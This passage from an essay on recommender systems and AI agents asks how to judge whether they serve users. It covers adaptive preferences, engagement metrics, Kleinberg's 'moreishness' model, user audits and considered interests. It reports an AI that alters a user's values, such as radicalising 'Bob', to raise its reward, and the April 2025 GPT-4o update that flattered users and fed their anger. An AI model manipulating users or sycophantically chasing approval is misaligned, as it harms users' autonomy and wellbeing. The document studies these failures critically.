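The main objection is that people constantly adapt in this way, often sensibly. Someone who can no longer run may come to prefer swimming without deciding to. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal can separate the good ones from the bad. The swimmer's preference passes this test, but the test relies on the person's judgment after the change, which an agent may have shaped.

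### Giving every self a vote

Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes that a person deciding what to do should take a weighted average of the utilities of her past, present and future selves. A future self who shares more of her present outlook may deserve more weight, and a past self may deserve some weight because she made sacrifices that the present self benefits from.

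The weights and the scales are hard to set. In the earlier example, an AI system can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Under his original values, each step of conspiracy theories scores −100 and each step of inaction scores 10. Under his altered values, each step of conspiracy theories scores 100. Over ten steps of conspiracy theories, he has his original values at the first step and his altered values at the other nine. If the values he holds at each step get equal weight, the average score is (−100 + 9 × 100)/10 = 80 per step. If the system does nothing, he keeps his original values throughout and the average is 10, so equal weighting favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

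The original Bob would need more than 45% of the weight to reverse the result, although he is present for only a tenth of the time. Changing the units of the altered Bob's scores could also reverse it, and no experiment has shown how to put the two Bobs' scores on one scale. If the altered Bob's scores were a tenth as large, the average would fall to (−100 + 9 × 10)/10 = −1, and inaction would score higher.

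Pettigrew wrote for people making decisions about their own lives. A software agent that applied his rule would have a further advantage, because its actions determine which future selves' preferences are counted. Giving less weight to selves who share little with the present one would reduce that advantage. It would also give less weight to the later preferences of the pupil who comes to love Bach, if the music changed her deeply enough.

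### The same numbers for corruption and growth

Carroll and colleagues have a precise name for disagreements like Bob's. In their 2024 model, which gives each cognitive state θ its own reward function R_θ, a situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy π satisfies

π ∈ argmax E[Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)] for every θ in Θ

The sum covers all the steps of the plan, and E is its expected value. Each θ supplies one fixed set of values for evaluating the whole plan, including the steps at which the person would hold different values. Θ contains every state the agent could bring about. A policy therefore meets the condition if it is best by every set of values the person could come to hold. If such a policy exists, it is the natural choice.

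Sometimes it is clear that an agent shouldn't change a user. In an example from the previous section, a user preferred inaction by 5 points both before and after the agent influenced her. Both of her selves agree that the agent should leave her alone, so an agent that changes her to collect higher scores is plainly wrong. Bob's case is ambiguous because his selves disagree. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, while the altered Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them.

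The fitness example, about a woman called Diana, uses the same numbers as Bob's. Once she is energised, Diana wants her AI trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired, although she knows she won't welcome it then. Many people would side with Diana's later preferences and Bob's earlier ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine a world that starts at random in one of the two stories. A general rule that uses only states, actions and rewards has to treat both stories alike, so it will give the wrong answer in one of them.

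The argument requires only two situations with the same numbers and different right answers, so it doesn't depend on siding with the trainer against Diana. Her case is open to dispute, since she may have good reason to want an evening on the sofa, and a trainer that overrules her is paternalistic.

Carroll and colleagues consider the objection that the numbers are the same only because the model leaves out what matters. They think it would be very hard in practice to elicit everything relevant from people and express it as rewards. They also acknowledge that their model lets people score actions but not the change from one set of values to another. If people could score that change, Diana could give a high score to becoming someone who enjoys exercise, and Bob could give a very low one to becoming a conspiracy theorist.

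That would add meta-preferences to the model, along with their weakness, which is that the altered Bob might rate his own conversion highly. The model also lacks facts that don't depend on which Bob we ask, including whether he requested the change, whether he could have stopped it partway, and whether the system showed him a fair sample of the evidence. These facts distinguish the music teacher from the radicalising feed more reliably than the changed person's approval does. A designer who wanted an agent to take them into account would have to record them separately, because a reward log contains none of them.

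## Engagement as the measure of success

A typical recommender's reward log records engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. Companies usually treat a rise in engagement as a sign that they are serving people better. The reliability of that sign depends on how closely people's use of a product matches what they want from it.

### The case for engagement

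A person's viewing choices look like better evidence of her tastes than her survey answers. When she watches videos for an hour, she gives up whatever else she could have done in that time. She can tell a survey that she likes documentaries without giving up anything, and her answer may describe the viewer she would like to be.

The economist Paul Samuelson gave this idea a formal basis in 1938. According to his theory of revealed preference, a person who picks one option when she could have had another shows that she prefers it. If her choices are consistent, an observer can work out her preferences without asking her. Burr and colleagues identify this assumption as one motive for collecting so much data on what people do online.

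Engagement data is also easy to collect, since every visit produces some, whereas platforms rarely learn what users say they want. Even a developer with no interest in profit would have trouble doing without it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a browser plug-in that reorders a feed purely for the user's benefit. If the plug-in had data only on what the user had done on the site, it too would have to favour whatever kept her there.

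Experiments also show that people use personalised feeds more. In the experiment on X described earlier, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement. On the revealed-preference view, the algorithm gave them more of what they wanted.

The moral argument for engagement is that second-guessing people's choices is paternalistic. Suppose a man reads celebrity gossip every lunchtime, and his news app starts replacing it with reports on trade policy because they are better for him. He could fairly ask what gives the app's designers the right to decide. Even Burr and colleagues, who are critics of engagement, ask whether steering readers from clickbait to healthier news would be a form of coercion.

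The argument assumes that people choose what they want, value most what they spend longest on, and know what else they could have had. It also requires us to count all of their choices, including setting a time limit on an app or deleting it. Many participants in the phone experiment described earlier used their apps heavily and also gave up money to keep limits on that use. Someone who trusts choices over words has to accept those limits as evidence along with the hours.

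An agent can predict clicks without any of these assumptions. As Burr and colleagues point out, past behaviour can be a good guide to future behaviour whether or not it reflects what a person really wants. The assumptions matter when a company treats clicks as proof that it is serving its users well.

### What companies count

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical paper on recommenders and authenticity, quotes a simplified version of the formula a social media platform might use to score a post:

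Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

Pr is the estimated probability of each event. With these weights, a 30% chance of a comment adds as much to a post's score as a 90% chance of a like. The formula weights angry and grateful comments equally.

The last three terms lower the score of posts that users might well click on. The researchers who devised the formula say that no real platform optimises for engagement alone. Platforms that use such penalties already second-guess their users to some extent, so it is harder for them to object to the practice on principle.

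*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study based on a field experiment at Netflix, reports that the company's recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs ratings, which Netflix uses as proxies for whether members will keep their subscriptions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of X's published ranking code, lists likes, replies, reposts, mutes and blocks among the signals the code uses.

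TikTok relies heavily on how long people watch each video, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026). Some users complain that they keep seeing the kinds of videos they have skipped or marked "not interested". If they are right, TikTok gives too little weight to one of the clearest choices a user can make.

### What users "cannot resist"

Citing two pieces of evidence, Burr and colleagues suggested in 2018 that agents might be learning what users "cannot resist" instead of what they really want.

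Moment, an app that tracks phone use, and the campaign group Time Well Spent collected figures on which apps people regretted using. People spent an average of 59 minutes a day on Facebook, and 64% of its users regretted their use. The apps that people regretted most also seemed to be the ones they used longest.

This counts against the assumption that people value most what they spend longest on. But an hour can include more regretted time than five minutes can, even if the user enjoyed most of it. A user who valued the first 40 minutes and regretted the rest could give the same answer as one who regretted the whole hour. People who install an app to track their phone use may also be unusually unhappy with how they use their phones. The figures suggest that many users spent longer on Facebook than they wanted to, but they don't show how much longer or whether Facebook's recommender was the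 reason.

The other evidence was a 2012 experiment by Hensinger, Flaounas and Cristianini, the last of whom also co-wrote the 2018 paper. They collected the most-clicked stories from the "Top Stories" sections of six news outlets, including the BBC, and paired them with less popular stories from the same section on the same day. A program learned from headlines and short descriptions alone to score how appealing a story looked to each outlet's readers. It could then predict better than chance which of two stories would get more clicks. When the researchers used the scoring learned from BBC readers to rank 33 British and American outlets, the *Daily Mirror*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Sun* all ranked above the BBC.

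Burr and colleagues ask why readers who click on the BBC's more tabloid-like stories don't simply read the tabloids. These readers chose to visit the BBC, but a recommender that learns only from clicks within the site would miss that choice and might gradually turn the site into the kind of tabloid they had decided not to read.

That is a good reason to distrust clicks, but it doesn't show that the readers were giving in to temptation, because nobody asked them what they had wanted to read. They may have wanted some light relief from a source they trusted. They may also have learned all they needed from a serious headline, but had to click on a teasing one to find out more. And the model describes the clicks of a whole audience, so a minority of frequent clickers could have influenced it heavily.

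### How engagement can rise while the user loses out

Kleinberg and colleagues show what would follow if people sometimes acted against their own wishes. In their example, a party guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, when she was hoping he would take it away. If she had been eating salad, refilling the bowl might have been right.

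In their model, a user of a media site makes decisions with two systems. System 1 is impulsive and responds only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the site at all. If an item appeals to system 1, the user moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. Four quantities describe the visit:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2, as long as it still wants more.
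- W is the value of what the user could have done with the time instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness".

The visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 may keep the user watching for another p/(1 − p) items on average. These are worth nothing to system 2, and each one costs her W in lost time. Adding the phases together gives:

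expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is below zero, the user stays away.

Suppose a video is worth 1.6 to a viewer, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is 0.8. She then wants five videos on average, for a total gain of 5 × 0.6 = 3. The table shows what happens as the site makes its videos more moreish without making them better.

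| Moreishness (p) | Videos per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.8 | None, because she stops visiting | 0 |

Up to the fourth row, each change makes her visits longer and less worthwhile. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when a site can change only its moreishness, the setting that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. If the site makes itself any more moreish, she quits abruptly, although its engagement figures had been improving until then.

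The site can't detect the problem from visit length. If better videos had raised q from 0.8 to 0.83, she would also have watched six per visit, but her utility would have risen to 3.6. With moreishness, six videos gave her only 2.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that draws people in may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each video's value also increases by 0.8p. Utility then rises with engagement at first, peaking at 4 when p is 0.5 and she watches six videos. After that it falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.87 and she watches between 11 and 12. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only up to the peak.

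Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the site's only goal is to make its users happy. It fails because it takes their behaviour as a record of their preferences. The users' tastes don't change in this model, so engagement can be a poor measure of success even when an agent doesn't change its users.

The model assumes that only system 2's preferences matter, so any pleasure system 1 gets from the extra videos counts for nothing. Someone who thinks guilty pleasures have some value would estimate smaller losses. The model also assumes that users know how much a visit is worth to them on average, so they can quit when visits stop being worthwhile, but real people may take longer to notice.

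The same reasoning applies to app design. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that features such as autoplay and enforced breaks affect how much control each system has, and that their effects depend on the content. Courts have begun to consider design too. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury mentioned earlier found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently. The jury was judging how the companies had behaved, and proof of heavy use could not have answered that question.

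### Asking users about their own feeds

Researchers can test whether engagement matches what people want by showing them posts and asking. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports such an audit from February 2023, with 806 American users of Twitter (now X). The researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the person whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

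| Outcome | Engagement-based feed, compared with the chronological one (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see more tweets like it, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see more tweets like it, political tweets only | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or own side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings towards political opponents | −0.17 |

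Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as a measure. But Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, and an observer who looked only at time could easily have overestimated how much they liked the selection. For political tweets, users preferred the ones they would have seen in date order to the ones the algorithm chose.

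The researchers also built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, mainly because it removed tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Using people's stated preferences therefore has a drawback too, although a platform could choose from far more than 20 tweets and might find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

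The audit covered only one moment in each person's use of Twitter, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Participants also rated every tweet, while they would normally scroll past most of them. Some may have said they wanted the tweets they thought they should want.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds with people's general values instead. According to *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026), 715 American users of X filled in a survey based on a standard list of 19 values, such as tradition, security and caring for others. A language model then judged which of these values each post in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, but the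 algorithm tended to promote posts that conflicted with them. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

The researchers recorded what people did on X over the next 24 hours. Likes and reposts generally went to posts that matched a person's values. Replies matched less well, and Democrats' replies went, on average, to posts that slightly conflicted with their values. X's algorithm gives replies a lot of weight, so the researchers suggest that people who argue with posts they dislike end up seeing more of them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the result by saying that people engage more with content they disagree with, which isn't true of likes or reposts.

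Giving likes more weight and replies less would probably help X, but someone would have to decide which actions express a real preference, which can't be done by counting them. The study also has a weakness that the Twitter audit avoids. A person may want to read posts that conflict with her values, either to learn what the other side thinks or because she enjoys an argument.

### Feeds ranked by something else

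If engagement is a poor measure of what people want, a feed built on another principle should look different. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested this by letting people choose which values their Twitter feeds should favour. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to the original. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06, so any two posts had only about a 53% chance of appearing in the same order in both feeds. People could tell the two versions apart, though less easily when they had combined several values. This doesn't show that the new feeds were better for them.

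The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues gives a better idea of how a different ranking affects people over time. The five rankings it tested had only small effects on use, as they did on the political attitudes described earlier. Active time on a desktop computer fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

The rise on X suggests that the company's own algorithm was not maximizing the time users spent there. A platform may therefore be able to improve its feed in other ways without losing engagement. But one ranking, which replaced political posts with posts meant to appeal to both parties, reduced the time people spent on X.

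People did not like the new feeds more. An index based on four questions about their recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their preconceptions challenged, and that these rankings may have pushed out posts people valued. The rankings were designed to improve relations between political groups, which a feed can do without giving each user more of what they want.

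People's feelings improved in a shorter experiment on X. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports that the test by Piccardi and others, which moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds, also affected how angry and sad people said they were while scrolling. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* gives the number of participants as 1,256. The two experiments suggest that removing posts that provoke people may do more for their experience than adding posts meant to be good for them.

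### When approval became the reward

A company could avoid some of these problems by asking users for explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Someone who stays up too late watching videos can still press thumbs-down. But relying on ratings can also go wrong, as the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, mentioned earlier, shows.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company released the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse, which OpenAI recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

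OpenAI had a sensible reason for training the model on users' ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, the company explains in passages quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. But in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem before release. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter article, some of its testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but their instructions covered tone and style, not sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people responded well to the new model, and the company decided to release it because of these results. User approval had also helped to train the model, and a test based on users' reactions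 was unlikely to catch a fault that they liked.

Time spent and approval are flawed measures of success for different reasons. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the viewer knows that the extra videos are a waste of time but watches them anyway, so more self-control would help. Someone who gives a flattering reply a thumbs-up may sincerely think it is good because she can't tell that it is wrong or one-sided, in which case self-control would not help. Participants in the advice experiments described earlier often called the sycophantic chatbot objective.

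Both measures record a person's reaction to something before its consequences are clear. A user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that urges her to quit her job. By the time she finds out whether the advice was good, six months later, her rating is already part of the training data.

### Return visits and long-term satisfaction

Netflix and OpenAI have looked for longer-term measures. Netflix aims for retention, and after the GPT-4o episode OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Clickbait and flattery that people come to resent should score lower on such measures.

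Retention is still a coarse measure. The viewer in the table above keeps coming back whether a visit is worth 3 to her or almost nothing, and leaves only when its value falls below zero. A site would learn more from a varied group of users, because those with better things to do would leave earlier. For example, if the viewer's time were worth 1.2 per video instead of 1, she would already have quit at a moreishness of 0.67. But once those users had gone, the site would be learning mostly from people with fewer alternatives. People may also return out of habit, which raises retention just as satisfaction does.

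Long-term satisfaction is closer to what people care about, but an agent may have influenced the person who reports it. In a poll described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, 44% preferred algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. People who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more, or heavy use may have led them to like those feeds. In either case, a company that surveyed its most loyal users would find that they approved of its algorithm.

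## The user's considered interests as the measure

A company could judge its agent by its users' considered interests rather than by the approval of its most loyal users. A person's considered interests are what she would want for herself after reflection, with adequate information. By this standard, an agent serves her well if it gives her what she would want on reflection, regardless of how long she uses it or how highly she rates it.

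The definition doesn't specify when the user reflects or how much she has to know. Different answers can lead to different verdicts on the same person's habit.

### Four answers from one viewer

Imagine a nurse who watches short videos in bed for about an hour every night and wishes she didn't. There are at least four ways to find out what she would want from the video app.

| Version of the standard | What it asks | Her answer | What the app should do |
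|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | What does she say she wants? | On Sunday afternoon, she says 20 minutes a night | Stop after 20 minutes |
| Retrospective endorsement | Looking back, is she glad she did it? | Most mornings she is, because the videos made her laugh | Carry on as before |
| Second-order desire | Which desires does she want to have? | She would like to want a novel instead | Help her give up the videos |
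| Informed advice | What would she advise herself if she knew the relevant facts? | Watch after late shifts, to unwind, but not before early ones | Follow her work schedule |

She can give all four answers without being confused or dishonest, because each question concerns a different moment or assumes different knowledge.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the idea of second-order desires in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished wanting to have a desire from wanting that desire to determine what one does. A doctor who treats addicts, for example, might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients, without wanting to take it. Frankfurt compared an addict who hates his craving, one who welcomes it, and one who has no opinion about it. All three take the drug, so a log of their behaviour would look the same.

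Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a second-order desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have special authority. If the nurse's wish to read novels came from a magazine article about screen time, it may represent her less well than her enjoyment of the videos does.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), based authority on information instead. He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant facts. The nurse's urge to watch is irrational if it would fade after she had pictured often enough how tired she would be the next morning. But a strong habit might survive any amount of picturing and so pass Brandt's test.

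In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton changed the question to what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids. Railton's version can also allow for a person's limitations. A nurse's fully informed self might know better ways to unwind and have no use for the videos, yet still recommend them to her tired actual self, who hasn't learned those other ways.

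### Whether a fully informed self is possible

To give advice about a whole life, the informed self would have to know what each possible life is like. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that descriptions would not be enough, because people can understand some lives only by living them. But living one life affects how a person experiences the next. Someone who has been a concert pianist can't then experience village life the way a person who has never left the village does.

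One way to avoid this problem is to suppose that the adviser forgets each life before starting another and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel doubted that this would produce a single point of view from which to rank the lives. He also worried that the adviser might see an ordinary life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

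Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that this adviser would hardly be the same person as the nurse. What a life is like depends partly on the personality of whoever lives it, so to appreciate every life open to her, the nurse would need traits she doesn't have, such as a love of solitude or of danger. She could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone with all those traits should determine what is good for her.

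These are serious problems for a theory of what makes a whole life go well, but evaluating a video app requires much less information. The nurse can judge an hour of videos after looking at a month of sleep records and spending a few weeks trying other ways to relax. Learning that the videos shortened her sleep by 40 minutes doesn't make her a different person. Asking for adequate rather than full information therefore avoids most of Sobel's and Rosati's objections.

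This reply is weaker for bigger decisions. Relying on a chatbot for companionship over many years is closer to choosing a way of life, and it may leave the user quite different from the person who was considering it. Somebody must also decide what information is adequate, and whoever decides has some control over the conclusion.

### The charge of paternalism

An app that cuts the nurse off at 11 p.m. on the grounds that she would want this if she knew more is relying on its model of her over her own understanding of herself. Defenders of the standard reply that it is based on her own values, not someone else's idea of a good evening.

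Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden challenge a similar reply in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). They criticise economists who try to work out what people would choose if they made no mistakes. They argue that this assumes, with little support, that everyone contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychology. If the nurse has no settled view beneath her changing moods, the app is inventing one for her.

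The objection is stronger against enforcing considered interests than against measuring them. A hospital can count how many patients recover without having the right to treat those who refuse. Similarly, a company could use considered interests to judge its recommender while letting people watch as much as they like. It would still have to choose a default for people who never change their settings. A default that maximises viewing time also favours one of the nurse's four answers over the others, so the company can't avoid the problem by going back to engagement as its measure.

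### Whether behaviour can show what people endorse

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown uses Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires to argue that recommenders lead people to act on desires they don't endorse. He calls acting on desires one does endorse "volitional alignment". He argues that social media feeds undermine it by design because they learn from behaviour that is weak evidence of second-order desires.

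Brown lists several reasons a user might skip one video and stop at the next for twelve seconds. The user may enjoy such videos and want more of them, or this one may just have caught her eye. She may think both videos are a waste of time and want something different. She may have hated the second one, or not have watched it at all because her husband was talking to her. The recommender records the same twelve seconds whichever explanation is true. Brown adds that pausing at something flashy is barely a decision.

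The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that observing people's behavior isn't enough to understand their preferences, and that we also need introspection and discussion. For example, an onlooker can't tell whether a smoker is enjoying a well-earned cigarette or is ashamed of having bought another pack.

The argument shows that the twelve seconds can't reveal what a viewer endorses, but behaviour can still be useful evidence, since some actions, such as setting a limit on an app, are more deliberate. A company can also ask a sample of users what they endorse and learn which patterns of behaviour tend to accompany which answers. In the Twitter audit described earlier, the researchers learned that the engagement-based selection served people poorly on political tweets only because they asked them. Brown's criticism therefore applies most clearly to systems that rely on behaviour alone,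 and he concludes that a better recommender could hardly avoid asking people what they want.

### When the agent has shaped the verdict

Asking users has its own weakness when the agent learns and can change them. People usually reflect on an agent after using it, and by then it may have influenced the values and beliefs they use to judge it. If it has, the standard is circular, because the agent has helped shape the judgment used to evaluate it.

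Suppose a company could build either of two feeds. The first would serve users as they are, and a year later 60 out of 100 would endorse it on reflection. The second would gradually change what users care about, and a year later 90 out of 100 would endorse it. If the company measured endorsement at the end of the year, it would choose the second feed. Giving users more information would not necessarily change the result, since they might know exactly what the feed had done and approve of it by their new standards.

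An agent can also distort reflection without changing anyone's values. Brown imagines Farah, a Muslim woman who considers herself progressive but sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslims. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, so she spends less time with her conservative relatives. But the feed may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood, in which case her decision rests on a false belief about the agent. Brown proposes that recommenders explain what "similar" means when they show that "similar" users liked something. This would correct Farah's mistake but would not help with values that the agent had already changed.

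There are three ways to obtain a more independent verdict.

A new user can say what she wants before the agent has influenced her, but she may not know what she would come to value. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. She probably would not have asked for either beforehand, and a feed that followed only her instructions might never have shown them to her. Brown suggests that a recommender could tell users which groups their behaviour resembles and ask whether they want more of what those groups like. That leaves some room for discovery, although the question may influence the answer.

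**Asking after a break.** Time away lets habits and cravings weaken. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. About 80% of those who deactivated agreed that it had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they reported using Facebook's mobile app 22% less than the control group. The break also reduced, by up to 14%, the payment people would need to give up Facebook for another four weeks.

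People's view of Facebook depended partly on whether they had been using it recently. The view they held after a break isn't necessarily the correct one, since people may forget what they enjoyed or justify a sacrifice they were paid to make. And a break can remove only the influences that fade. A reader who has come to despise his political opponents may still despise them a month after leaving the feed, especially if his new friends share his opinion.

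Researchers could randomly assign new users to an agent or to no agent, then ask both groups to judge the agent. The second group would judge it without being influenced by it, but also without having used it. Someone who has never listened to opera is a poor judge of whether a year of opera was worth it. The comparison would also give only group averages, so it couldn't show whether a particular user would have held a different view without the agent.

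The comparison is still useful because a company might otherwise measure a wish that its own product helped create, such as the wish for AI companionship in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots.

The three methods are more useful together than separately. The table shows what could explain why a user who objected beforehand approves after a year.

| Does she approve after a long break? | Do well-informed people who never used it approve? | Likely explanation |
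|---|---|---|
| No | No | A habit or attachment that has faded |
| Yes | Yes | She learned something that others can recognise |
| Yes | No | An acquired taste, or a lasting change in her values |

The last row includes both the pupil who came to love Bach and the reader who became proud of his hostility. To separate them, we would also need to know how each change came about.

### Surveys and delayed questions

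YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, according to *On YouTube's recommendation system* (Goodrow, 2021). It counts time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watchtime". Most viewings never receive a rating, so YouTube trained a model to predict how viewers would have answered, and tests the model on survey responses not used in training.

A low response rate can bias such a model. Suppose a company surveys 1,000 contented users and 1,000 discontented ones, and 3% of the first group reply but only 1% of the second. The company gets 40 replies, a response rate of 2%. Thirty of them come from contented users, so satisfaction appears to be 75% when it is really 50%. Sending more surveys would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate. Testing the model on held-out replies wouldn't reveal the error, because those replies have the same bias.

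How the question is asked matters too. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. Neither "Did you enjoy this?" nor "Was this worth your time?" is therefore neutral, and the two could produce different feeds.

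A company can also wait before asking for a rating. By the next morning, the nurse knows how well she slept, which she couldn't have known when she pressed thumbs-up at midnight. But she can't remember a hundred short clips separately, so she can give one rating for the whole hour, and the recommender then has to infer which clips led to it.

### Wishes that people don't follow

Some people install software to enforce their own wishes. The app one sec, for example, makes them wait a moment when they open an app they want to use less, and offers them the chance to turn back. Grüning, Riedel and Lorenz-Spreen studied 280 of its users over six weeks in *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023). People turned back 36% of the time, and by the sixth week they tried to open the apps 37% less often than in the first.

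They also went ahead 64% of the time, although they had chosen to be interrupted. Some of those visits must have had a good reason, such as answering a message, but others were probably the kind of use they had hoped to avoid. A log can't separate the two, so the 64% doesn't measure how often people acted against their considered interests.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 6,488 people that compared recommendations based on what people ideally wanted to choose with recommendations based on what they tended to choose. The recommendations based on ideals got somewhat fewer clicks, but the people who received them felt better off, thought their time was better spent and said they were more likely to use the service again. This supports using ideals as a guide, although participants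 answered soon afterwards and may have been pleased by a flattering picture of their own tastes.

Platforms already offer controls that let people state their wishes, but many users don't see the point of using them, according to a review by Stray and others that Brown cites. Those users may be right. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a Mozilla study of 22,722 YouTube users, estimated how many unwanted recommendations each control prevented. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43%, "dislike" 12% and "not interested" 11%. Low use of the controls is therefore poor evidence that people don't care what they see. Brown points out that people might respond differently to a recommender they could talk to.

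Language models let users write instructions in their own words. The nurse could tell an assistant, "Show me funny videos after late shifts, but suggest a book before early ones." *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes systems that put such instructions into the model's context along with past interactions. The method requires no retraining, but long histories must be summarised, which loses information. Instructions also affect a model's surface behaviour more easily than its underlying reasoning.

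Gârbacea reports that personalised models do 15% to 30% better than others on the personalisation benchmark LaMP. That shows how well a model can fit its output to a particular user, but the user might not endorse the habits it has learned to fit. The model also has to distinguish lasting preferences from passing ones. If a nurse tells it at midnight to ignore an instruction she wrote on Sunday, she may have changed her mind, or she may have written the instruction for exactly this situation.

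### Inferring value from return visits

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate what people value without asking them. It assumes that an item can bring someone back to a site in two ways. Instant gratification has a strong effect that fades quickly, while real usefulness has an effect that lasts. In simplified form, an item seen s days ago raises the user's current rate of visits by

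g × e^(−s/τ₁) + u × e^(−s/τ₂)

Here g is the item's gratification and u its usefulness. The constants τ₁ and τ₂ set how slowly each effect fades, with τ₂ much larger than τ₁.

Suppose τ₁ is 1 day and τ₂ is 30 days. A clickbait video has a g of 0.5 and a u of 0, while a good lecture has 0.1 for both. After one day, the clickbait adds 0.18 visits a day and the lecture adds 0.13. After a week, the clickbait adds almost nothing and the lecture still adds 0.08. A recommender based only on next-day visits would choose the clickbait, while one that estimated u would choose the lecture.

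Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under their model's assumptions, enough data can separate the two effects, and they demonstrate the method on synthetic data. For real users, the weak point is the assumption that only usefulness lasts. The phone experiment described earlier suggests that habits can last for weeks too, and this method could misclassify them as usefulness.

### What developers say about users' interests

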